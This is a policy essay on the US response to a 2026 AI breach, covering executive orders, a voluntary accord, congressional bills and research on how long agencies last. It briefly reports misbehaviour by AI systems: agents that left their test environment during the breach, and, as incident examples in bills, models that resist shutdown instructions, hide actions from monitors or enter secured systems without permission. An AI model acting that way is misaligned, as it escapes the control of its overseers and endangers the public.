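Members of the Force met the companies again on 3 December, 65 days after the Accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report by the news site Semafor that they set official deadlines for four central goals of what it calls a "nonbinding accord". CNA (2026) gives the dates from a White House statement:

- By **31 December 2026**, the companies will form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting their controls into practice.
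- By **31 January 2027**, they will have minimum standards for those controls. They will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review their compliance.

These dates make the Accord easier to check. In January, for example, anyone can ask a company to name its auditor. But the companies will set the minimum standards themselves, a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor. Nobody has announced a penalty for missing a date.

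The Force may not last long enough to pursue the matter. If its 120 days run from the first meeting, they end on 12 February 2027, twelve days after the final deadline. Trump could extend that period with another post.

### What changed in law

| Date in 2026 | Instrument | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Authority inside the government, because the NSA's director now decides which models count as covered |
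| 12 to 30 June | Commerce Department export-control directive | No new power, but Commerce applied an existing coercive power to two models |
| Unpublished as of 13 October | Review framework under Executive Order 14409 | Coordination with developers, possibly with pressure behind it |
| 29 September | White House Accord, a voluntary agreement | The companies' promises |
| 29 September | Executive Order 14434 | Vocabulary |
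| 4 October | Social media post, then a charter | Coordination among agencies |
| 3 December | Agreement at a meeting | A schedule for the promises |

Only the directive clearly involved coercive power over a developer, and that power came from a statute Congress had passed eight years earlier for a different purpose. The NSA's new role drew far less attention than the Accord and the Force, but it is the more important legal change. If Congress or a future president made the framework compulsory, the NSA's decision about which models are covered would determine who had to comply.

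The change would also give the NSA, an intelligence agency, the central role in a job that had belonged to NIST, a civilian laboratory. The NSA knows more about hacking than NIST does and can test models against real classified threats. But it works in secret, so researchers outside the government will find it much harder to check whether it has drawn the line sensibly.

### The argument over acting without Congress

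Trump has defended this approach mainly by pointing to competition with China. He has rejected calls for more regulation, saying it would hold the United States back in that competition, according to NDTV. Clayton similarly told *The Wall Street Journal* that not coming first would be high-risk, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). The White House's fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits Trump with a new era of innovation after he removed Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies".

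That is an argument against burdensome rules, whoever makes them. A better argument for executive action in particular is that AI changes faster than Congress can amend a law. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, so a threshold like Biden's 10^26 operations may look sensible one year and miss dangerous models a few years later. The NSA's director can revise a classified test whenever a new model makes it obsolete. Congress could give an agency the same flexibility to update the threshold, but it would first have to pass the law.

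The administration moved more slowly than one might expect. Trump and the companies signed the Accord 78 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and the Accord's first deadline falls 171 days after the attack. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration by statute, with money and legal powers, 69 days after September 11. The comparison is harsh on Trump, because the Hugging Face attack put far less pressure on Congress and the president than September 11 did. But executive action is fast only when the president wants to use it, and Commerce's directive shows how quickly the administration could act against a developer when it chose to.

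Critics in Congress say the Force is too weak. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that it lacks a durable strategy authorized by Congress. Another Democrat, Josh Gottheimer, questioned whether it would produce real protections or just good publicity. Trahan is right that a later president could drop the Accord and the Force without a vote. CAISI's survival suggests that a useful body with no statute can outlast the president who wanted it, but Lutnick kept a staff with technical skills that his administration needed. The Force has four officials who already have other jobs, so a new president would have much less to gain from keeping it.

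By contrast, Conner's complaint about licensing implies that the government may already have too much unregulated influence over developers. Both criticisms can be correct. A company can ignore the Accord without legal penalty, but one that has annoyed the administration may fear another directive. How strictly the government treats a developer then depends heavily on that developer's relations with the White House. That is bad for public safety if a careless company is on good terms with the president, and unfair to a careful company that isn't.

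Clayton, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before he joined the administration, has offered finance as a better model. He has pointed to the way the SEC and the Federal Reserve worked out risk models with the industry. He is right that banks know their own risks well and that a regulator should use what they know. But banks also cooperate because Congress gave the Federal Reserve the power to examine their books and restrict their business, and brokers cooperate because Congress gave the SEC the power to fine them.

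## Bills in Congress on frontier AI and the time they would take

Only Congress could give an agency powers like these over AI developers. By early December 2026, members had introduced several bills to do so, but Congress had passed none. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) found the bill still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, 126 days after its introduction.

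The copy of Lieu and Moran's bill on Lieu's website carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so they did not write it in two days. As with Mac Thornberry's homeland security bill in 2001, the text existed before the disaster gave other members a reason to read it.

### A shutdown power in Homeland Security

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security 90 days from enactment to require the largest AI companies to keep a working means of cutting off users and shutting their systems down. The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. This would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the operator offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

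The secretary could order a shutdown, or a milder measure, after a "covered incident". Examples include a model that resists a shutdown instruction, hides its actions from a monitoring system, or unintentionally causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. It would also have 60 days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

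Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company just above the revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day from its system, so it could not afford to defy an order for long. A much larger developer might be able to, at least for a few weeks.

The bill might not have covered the breach that brought it attention. It covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and it applies only to systems that companies offer to others. OpenAI's agents started from an internal test of an unreleased model. A secretary could argue that the breach was not red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and this argument does not address the model being unreleased. A committee could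 fix both problems with a short amendment.

### Three bills for a regulator in Commerce

On the same day that Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. They had published a 269-page draft of a broader AI bill on 4 June. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, says that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject.

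The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a bill that would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write rules, receive incident reports and license private firms to assess the very largest developers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning roughly 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A provisional suspension order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding.

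These orders extend to internal use, so they could stop a model that its developer had not released. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, also requires developers to report loss of control of a model, with no exception for testing. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach under this bill.

The FRONTIER Act would also take some power away from the government. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders. Commerce could no longer use export controls for that purpose, which critics of its June directive against Anthropic might welcome, but it could still cite another reason for using them, such as access by foreign users. A developer would get a written explanation, a hearing at which the secretary had to justify the order, and a way to challenge it in court.

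Trahan's summary of the bill supports the complaint in the title of another LessWrong essay, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The summary introduces the under secretary in the definitions, as someone the Secretary of Commerce appoints, and none of the nine sections it describes sets up or funds an office. Even if the law were never repealed, a later secretary who disliked it could leave the under secretary with a handful of staff. The bill has no obvious counterpart to the clause that protected FEMA's functions in court.

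The SAFE AI Act would go further. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline on 19 November, in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge it the strongest of the three Commerce bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release. (Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different bill with the same name.)

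The SAFE draft would also greatly expand the powers of CAISI, Commerce's testing center, which currently cannot fine anyone. CAISI could limit how quickly a developer's models gain new abilities and set a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalize what the Trump administration already does through its voluntary review. The bill would probably also give developers a formal standard and a right of appeal, which the review lacks.

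| Bill | Who would hold authority | Main power and penalty | Effect on state law | When powers begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | Shutdown orders after an incident; up to $20 million a day for defiance | Leaves state AI safety laws alone | Orders at enactment; rules due in 90 days |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce and a new under secretary | Orders suspending a model; up to $10 million a day, and criminal penalties for willful violations | As introduced, bars new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports; as revised, overrides only weaker state laws | Three sets of rules due in 180 days |
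| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Secretary of Commerce and CAISI | Blocking releases and limiting growth in abilities; developers liable for their models' unintended acts against others | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Halting orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in Commerce | License required before release | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Licensing only once the regulator is running |

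All three Commerce bills give the job to a department that also promotes American business, which is a milder version of the conflict inside the Minerals Management Service. Democrats may also find it awkward to give emergency powers to the current Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, whom they do not trust. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with his family influenced his decisions on chip exports.

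### The Sanders and Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in both houses in September. The bill would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports a proposed penalty of 20 years in prison for developing superintelligence.

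Under the other bills, developers keep working while the government gets ready. Sanders and Casar would make developers wait for the new agency, so AI companies would want it to open as soon as possible. Delay normally helps a regulated industry, and making developers wait is a clever way to remove that advantage, but it is also a large part of why the bill would be so hard to pass.

The definition could also cause problems, because some existing models might already meet it if only one or two of its criteria were required. The criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission, and keep running when a human tries to shut the system down.

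Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. In an outline for legislation on 30 November, described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. He also supported letting the government block unsafe models.

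An earlier draft bill from Anthropic would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before halting a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. This would protect companies from an arbitrary secretary, but it could delay action by days in an emergency. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could act first and defend the order afterwards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

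### Eighteen months after enactment

The delay in the SAFE draft starts only when the bill becomes law. Even if Congress enacted it by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, most of its measures would begin in July 2028, nearly two years after the Hugging Face attack.

A later date is much more likely. The Homeland Security Act took 410 days from the first Senate bill to Bush's signature. At the same pace, counting from the November outline, the SAFE AI Act would become law in early January 2028, and most of it would begin 18 months later, in July 2029. For most of the act to begin before Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, it would have to become law by about 20 July 2027. Otherwise, appointing the people who carry it out would fall to the next president, who might not want to do so.

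The secretary could issue halting orders almost immediately but would need evidence to use them well. Most of that evidence would come from evaluators, and the part of the bill that covers them seems likely to be implemented later. Until then, the secretary would depend on existing voluntary tests, whatever developers chose to report, and news of an accident.

The sponsors have a reasonable case for a long delay, even though Hashim and colleagues consider it the bill's biggest problem. CAISI would need to hire people who understand frontier models, at government pay, and to write safety standards that could survive a lawsuit. Shorter deadlines might not produce faster results. Commerce had not finished Biden's rule on reports from AI developers when he left office, and the FRONTIER Act would give the department 180 days to write three sets of rules, each harder than that one.

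Congress could shorten the wait by letting existing CAISI staff start testing at enactment, under temporary standards that would apply until the final rules were ready. The temporary standards would probably be crude, and some developers would sue. Still, it seems odd to let the government halt a model 18 months before most of the evaluators have a right to examine one.

### Committees and the end of the session

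Any bill that has not become law by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, a U.S. Senate bill led by the Republican Mitt Romney, lapsed this way in the previous Congress. It would have established a regulator, the AI Safety Review Office, in the Department of Commerce.

Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. In September, Obernolte also hoped for a December vote on a combined AI package, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By late November, Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte.

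Obernolte and Trahan's June draft covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curriculums and job training as well as frontier models. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it into 11 bills. The Science Committee approved its share in July, but none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow."

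Even the narrower FRONTIER Act went to two committees, Energy and Commerce and then Science (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act belongs to a third committee. Committees tend to prefer laws that give power to a department they oversee, so whether Congress chooses the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Commerce may depend partly on which chairman acts first.

House leaders overcame this problem in 2002 by creating a special committee. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker in January, had not ruled out a select panel on AI. But some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues.

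### Democratic majorities and the president's veto

Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections of 3 November. By 1 December they held at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and they will have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. Lieu will join the House leadership as caucus chair, which should help his bill reach the floor.

In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That figure probably overstates support for a frontier AI regulator. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers, and people who are angry about their electricity bills may not care who tests new AI models.

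| Step in the new Congress | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | About 31 |

Democrats could plausibly find four Republican senators to vote with them. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants Congress to act, names Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as Republican leaders on the issue. In 2025, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill for mandatory federal testing. The veto is a much bigger obstacle. Wiblin says in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the two-thirds majorities needed to override it would be hard to reach at present levels of concern unless Congress weakened the rules until they did little good.

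Trump has not promised to veto any particular bill, but he has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI, as MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* notes. In December, he can also block a bill by not signing it if Congress adjourns for good within ten days of sending it to him, not counting Sundays. Congress then gets no chance to override him.

#### What Trump might want in return

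The revised bills offer Trump less than the earlier ones did. He has tried to stop states from regulating AI, and only Congress can override state laws outright. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presented the original bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Trump could have signed it and claimed a victory over California. Trahan's November version would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one, so signing it would add federal regulation without creating a uniform standard.

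Trahan had good reasons to change it. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and that a second attempt to block state laws, in the defense bill for fiscal 2026, also failed. Some conservatives dislike overriding state laws as much as Democrats do. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter" in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Overriding state laws may be the best way to win Trump's signature, but it may well lose the votes a bill needs to pass Congress.

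A smaller bill might avoid the problem. Wiblin is less sure here, but he sees signs that two-thirds of Congress might support kill switches, incident reporting, or protection for AI employees who report dangers. Trump's task force plans to examine a legal duty to report incidents, so he might sign a bill creating that duty.

### The annual defense bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, and members attach measures to it that would struggle to pass on their own. Congress enacted FEMA's protections the same way, as part of a spending bill. To block one AI clause in the defense bill, a president would have to veto the whole bill, including much that the Pentagon and his own party want.

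Congress passed much of the existing law on AI as part of annual defense acts. The Export Control Reform Act, which Commerce used against Anthropic's models in June, was part of the defense act for fiscal 2019. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which is the basis for NIST's work on AI and now supports CAISI's work, was part of the defense act for fiscal 2021. Trump vetoed that defense act in December 2020 for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode him nine days later.

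The strongest push in the bill for fiscal 2027 is for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China. Republican Speaker Mike Johnson and Jeffries have both supported adding them, after a scandal over contacts between Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Schiff and Senator Banks have also offered an amendment on collaboration against AI security risks. The Congressional Record lists it among the amendments held for possible consideration.

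None of this would create a regulator for frontier AI. Negotiators on a defense bill usually drop any provision that might endanger the rest of the bill, as they did with the override of state laws. A shutdown power like Lieu's might fit in such a bill because it is short and concerns security. Far more members would find something to object to in the SAFE draft, which includes embedded evaluators and new liability rules.

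### States have moved first

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek civil penalties, according to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has a closely related statute, SB 315.

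California and New York had some advantages over Congress. In each state, one party controlled both the legislature and the governor's office, and neither state's senate needs 60 percent of its members to end a debate. The state laws were also more modest than the federal bills. SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose information, and it does not let the state stop a release. Even so, New York allowed a year between signing its law and the law taking effect, which makes the 18 months in the SAFE draft look less extreme.

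California may now seek stronger powers. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from experts he had convened by executive order in September. They include mandatory independent testing, limits on AI systems that design their own successors, and a state power to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The legislature would probably have to pass a law to create the shutdown power, and the Justice Department would likely challenge it. But Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, so other states may seek stronger powers too.

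## What the cases have in common and where they differ

By 3 December 2026, 143 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. That isn't slow by past standards. Of the four statutes that reorganized agencies after earlier disasters, only the act creating the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) became law within 143 days.

The table compares seven responses, with times given in days from each disaster. For frontier AI, the count starts on 13 July 2026, the last day of the attack. The table leaves out bodies that did not result from a single disaster, such as CAISI and the original FEMA. A dash marks a missing figure.

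| Disaster and response | First act, and day signed | Day open | New coercive power? | Later statute? | Legal existence | Function | Staff and budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island: stronger NRC chair | Presidential directive, 254 | 553 at the latest | No | Plan cleared Congress on day 442; statute ratified it in 1984 | In force | Continues | Cuts ordered in 2025 |
| September 11: TSA | Statute, 69 | 434 (legal deadline) | Yes | Began as one | In force | Continues | – |
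| September 11: Homeland Security | Executive order, 27 | 536 | Little; mostly moved existing powers | Day 440 | In force | Continues | – |
| September 11: Director of National Intelligence | Executive orders, 1,081 | 1,318 | No, but more control of agencies' money | Day 1,193 | In force | Continues | Staff roughly halved since January 2025 |
| Katrina: protections for FEMA | Statute, 401 | Already open | No | Began as one | In force | Continues | Net loss of about 1,400 staff in fiscal 2025 |
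| Deepwater Horizon: MMS split | Secretarial order, 29 | 529 | No | None | Leasing and safety merged again in July 2026; revenue still separate | Inspections continue | Staff losses in 2025 |
| Hugging Face: AI accord and task force | Order on vocabulary and a voluntary accord, 78 | 94 (first meeting) | No | None | Both in place, the task force for 120 days | Coordination only | No known budget |

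### Signing early and opening late

The time from disaster to signature varied widely, but most of the new arrangements were due to start after a similar interval. The TSA, the two offshore bureaus, the Department of Homeland Security and the stronger NRC chair were all due to be working between 434 and 553 days after the disaster, or roughly 14 to 18 months. The Director of National Intelligence took much longer, mainly because Congress did not seriously consider the idea until the 9/11 Commission reported.

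Salazar signed his order first and did most of the planning later, so his bureaus opened 500 days after he signed. Homeland Security opened only 96 days after Bush signed the act, partly because officials had spent much of 2002 working out what would go into it. So an early signature can mean that the difficult work has been postponed. The comparison is rough, since a department can open long before its parts work well together. But a new body's hiring and rules are probably a better guide to when it will be useful than the date on the order.

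### When Congress follows an order

In five of the seven cases, a president or secretary acted before Congress did. The exceptions are the TSA, which needed new money, and the Katrina act, which restricted the secretary himself.

In all four cases, Congress legislated when the reform required something that no existing official could lawfully do. Only the TSA closely fits the narrower rule that statutes follow when a reform needs new money or coercive power. Congress created Homeland Security mainly to move agencies between departments. The intelligence act gave a new director some control over other departments' money, and the Katrina act protected an agency from its own department.

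Even the broader rule describes only the statutes that passed. The fixed-term safety director proposed after Deepwater Horizon also required a statute, but Congress never passed one. Perhaps the more effective an executive order is, the weaker the case for a statute becomes. Salazar's order may have reduced the pressure to legislate, while Tom Ridge's lost disputes with cabinet departments added to it.

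An obvious weakness in an executive order does not always lead Congress to pass a statute soon afterward. *Agencies by Presidential Design* (Howell and Lewis 2002) describes the Fair Employment Practices Commission, which Franklin Roosevelt created by executive order to combat racial discrimination in the defense industries. The commission could investigate complaints but not prosecute anyone. A bill to let it issue binding orders died in committee, and Congress did not create a statutory equivalent until 1964, more than twenty years after Roosevelt's order.

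John F. Kennedy created the Peace Corps by executive order after Republicans dismissed the idea as a "juvenile experiment". By the time Congress moved to authorize it by statute, it had 362 employees in Washington and 600 volunteers in eight countries. Closing it would have meant fighting the groups that had grown up around it, so in this case an effective order made a statute easier to pass.

Funding may explain why Kennedy soon had to go to Congress over the Peace Corps, while Salazar could set up his bureaus without changing the law. The Peace Corps was a new activity that needed new appropriations, whereas Salazar's bureaus inherited the staff and funding of the agency they replaced. A president may therefore never need to persuade Congress when reorganizing existing offices by order, but eventually has to when the order creates a new activity.

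### Agencies created since 1946

Seven well-known cases are a poor basis for general rules. They are well known partly because the disasters were large and the reforms important, so they leave out the many small offices that a secretary set up and a successor closed. Howell and Lewis studied the 425 agencies created between 1946 and 1995 and listed in the *United States Government Manual*, the government's official directory. They excluded advisory commissions, international bodies, and research and educational institutions.

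| | Statute | Executive order | Secretarial order | Reorganization plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies created | 180 | 43 | 172 | 30 |
| Had their own line in the budget | 70.8% | 41.9% | 48.5% | 86.7% |
| Regulated the economy | 4.5% | 20.9% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Had appointees with fixed terms | 31.2% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Average years lasted | 17.6 | 8.8 | 12.1 | 18.6 |

Fifty-eight percent of the agencies came from orders or reorganization plans. Presidents also created up to 2.5 more agencies a year on their own in wartime. War is the closest thing to a disaster in these data, so the wartime increase supports the finding that orders usually come first.

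The data also support a link between statutes and larger starting budgets. Among agencies with their own budget line, those created by statute started with an average of $4.1 billion in 1992 dollars, compared with $174 million for those created by executive order.

Howell and Lewis counted new organizations, and regulators were a larger share of those created by order than of those created by statute. This is consistent with the claim that new coercive power comes from Congress, because a new regulator can inherit existing powers, as Salazar's enforcement bureau did.

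Howell and Lewis also found that presidents relied more on orders when members of Congress were far apart politically. Going from a fairly united Congress to a fairly divided one raised the probability that a new agency came from executive action by 10 or 18 percent, depending on how they measured division. But the study suggests that presidents relied on orders less when the other party controlled Congress, though this result was weaker when agencies were counted year by year. Howell and Lewis think a hostile Congress may be less willing to fund what a president creates alone.

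The averages in the last row of the table are the hardest to compare because the records end in 1997. An agency that Congress created in 1990 is counted as lasting at most seven years, even if it is still open today. Every agency created by reorganization plan dates from 1980 or earlier, so each had time to last at least 17 years. This difference may largely explain why plans have the highest average. Researchers call this problem censoring, and Howell and Lewis warn that their averages do not correct for it.

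### How a hazard rate works

A hazard rate avoids much of the problem. It is the chance that an agency open at the start of a given year closes during that year. If a government creates 100 agencies at once and closes 10 of them in the first year, the hazard rate for that year is 10 percent. If it closes 9 of the remaining 90 in the second year, the rate is again 10 percent. An agency still open when the study ends counts as a survivor for every year so far, so nobody has to guess when it will close.

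*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) used this method on 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had closed. The article gives this as 62 percent, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent, which is also the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the study. The data contain 6,550 yearly observations, so about 3.8 percent of the agencies closed in an average year.

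Statutory agencies were about half as likely to close in any year as agencies created by executive action, after Lewis allowed for size, political conditions and whether an agency was meant to be temporary. A small difference in a yearly rate has a large effect over time, as this calculation with invented rates of 4 and 2 percent shows:

| Years after creation | Still open if 4% close each year | Still open if 2% close each year |
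|---|---|---|
| 15 | 54% | 74% |
| 50 | 13% | 36% |

*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004), a later article using nearly the same data, estimated that statutory agencies were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to last 15 years and 20 to 30 points more likely to last 50.

In the 2002 study, the hazard rate also rose by about 67 percent when the president came from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created, and by 236 percent when control of both the White House and Congress passed from one party to the other. On these figures, a statutory agency facing a complete change of power is in more danger than an order-based agency that has not faced one.

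The 2004 article also estimated that regulatory agencies had a 48 percent chance of surviving 50 years, compared with 25 percent for other agencies. Commissions were less likely to survive than agencies with a single head, unless they had fixed terms and rules requiring members from both parties. Since *Trump v. Slaughter* weakened commissioners' protection from dismissal, fixed terms probably help less than Lewis estimated.

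Carpenter and Lewis (2004) argue in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that politicians tend to wait until they have learned how an agency performs before closing it, because closure is costly and hard to reverse. In their model, the risk of closure does not simply fall as an agency ages. If they are right, surviving the first year or two is weak evidence of a new agency's prospects.

Lewis counted an agency as closed if the government abolished it, or if its name, location and functions all changed. By that standard, FEMA survived its move into Homeland Security in 2003, while the Minerals Management Service ended in 2011 even though its inspectors kept visiting rigs. His results therefore measure the survival of organizations, which is closest to what this account calls legal existence. They do not measure how long the work lasted or how many people remained to do it.

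It also isn't always clear whether a statute or executive action created an agency. Vanderbilt University's *Note on data use* (2018) reports that later corrections to the data moved some agencies from the statutory group to the executive one. These changes could alter the estimated gap somewhat, though nothing suggests they would eliminate it.

### How long orders and programs last

Many executive orders do not create an agency, so researchers have studied their survival separately. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, used data from 1937 to 2013 to analyze how long orders lasted before a president revoked them. She argued that an order's survival depends on its features and on political conditions, particularly how much a later president disagrees with the one who signed it.

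Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, corrected errors in her data and extended them to January 2021, covering nearly 6,500 orders. Presidents had never revoked about 74 percent of them. An order had an 11 percent chance of revocation during the next full presidential term, and the chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the successor came from the other party. Most revocations came from presidents of the same party as the one who had signed the order, and in 29 percent of cases the same president had signed and revoked it.

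These numbers make executive orders look safer than they are, because an order can remain in force for decades after everyone has stopped using it. In 1986, Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders in a single order, about 23 percent of all the revocations in Thrower's original data, and the White House described them as "obsolete or inactive". Bush's order creating the Office of Homeland Security was also still in force after the office had lost most of its work.

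The political findings are also fragile. When Lowande and Poznansky reran Thrower's analysis with different sets of control variables, most of the estimated effects could be positive, negative or too uncertain to determine their direction. The effect of disagreement between presidents was the most consistent.

Their own explanation is that some orders, such as those that sell land, move property or assign staff to a new purpose, have results that a successor can't easily undo. Presidents revoked 21 percent of these orders, compared with 30 percent of the rest. Task forces that borrow existing staff are easily undone, which matches the difference between CAISI, which has its own technical staff, and the Super Intelligence Force.

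None of these studies covers 2025, when the number of executive orders jumped. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026), a report from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, counts 239 that year, 225 of them from Donald Trump. He signed 220 in his entire first term, according to the Pew Research Center. A successor will have far more orders to revoke than usual, but it is too early to know how long the new ones will last.

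Programs created by Congress can disappear too. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) found that Congress often restructures or ends them, and suggested that this is more likely when its party makeup differs greatly from that of the Congress that created them. University of Chicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that the study covered all 2,059 federal programs established between 1971 and 2003, and that the number of programs ending rose in Reagan's first year.

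A speaker in a discussion published by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, summarized the study's rates. In each of its first ten years, a program had a 4 to 5 percent chance of changing or ending, and a 1 percent chance of ending. About 15 percent of programs ended within twenty years. A steady annual rate of 1 percent would have ended 18 percent of them, so the 1 and 15 percent figures are consistent if the risk of ending falls as programs age, as the speaker also said.

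Agencies closed at nearly four times that rate. The two samples cover different periods, and the program figures are rounded and second-hand, so the exact ratio means little. But a program is closer to a function than to an organization, and the gap fits most of the cases, in which the work outlasted the body that first did it. Lewis also observes that when the government closes an agency, it usually gives the agency's functions to another one.

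### The selection problem

All of this evidence suggests that statutory agencies last longer, but it doesn't show that the statute is the reason, because of what social scientists call a selection problem. An agency with many supporters is more likely to get a statute, and it would also be more likely to survive without one.

An invented example shows how comparing the survival rates of agencies created by statute and by executive order can mislead. Suppose a statute gives an agency no protection and only public support affects survival. The government creates 100 popular agencies, of which 80 last twenty years, and 100 unpopular ones, of which 40 do. Congress creates 80 of the popular agencies and 20 of the unpopular ones by statute, and presidents create the rest by executive order. After twenty years, 72 of the 100 statutory agencies survive (64 popular and 8 unpopular), compared with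 48 of the 100 created by order (16 popular and 32 unpopular). Statutes appear to raise survival by 24 percentage points, but the whole difference arises because more of the statutory agencies were popular.

Howell and Lewis give a good reason to expect this kind of sorting. They argue that if an agency has broad support in Congress, a president does better to create it by statute and secure its future. Orders are more useful for agencies that Congress would fund but could not agree to create. These agencies start with weaker support, so one would expect more of them to fail whatever their legal basis.

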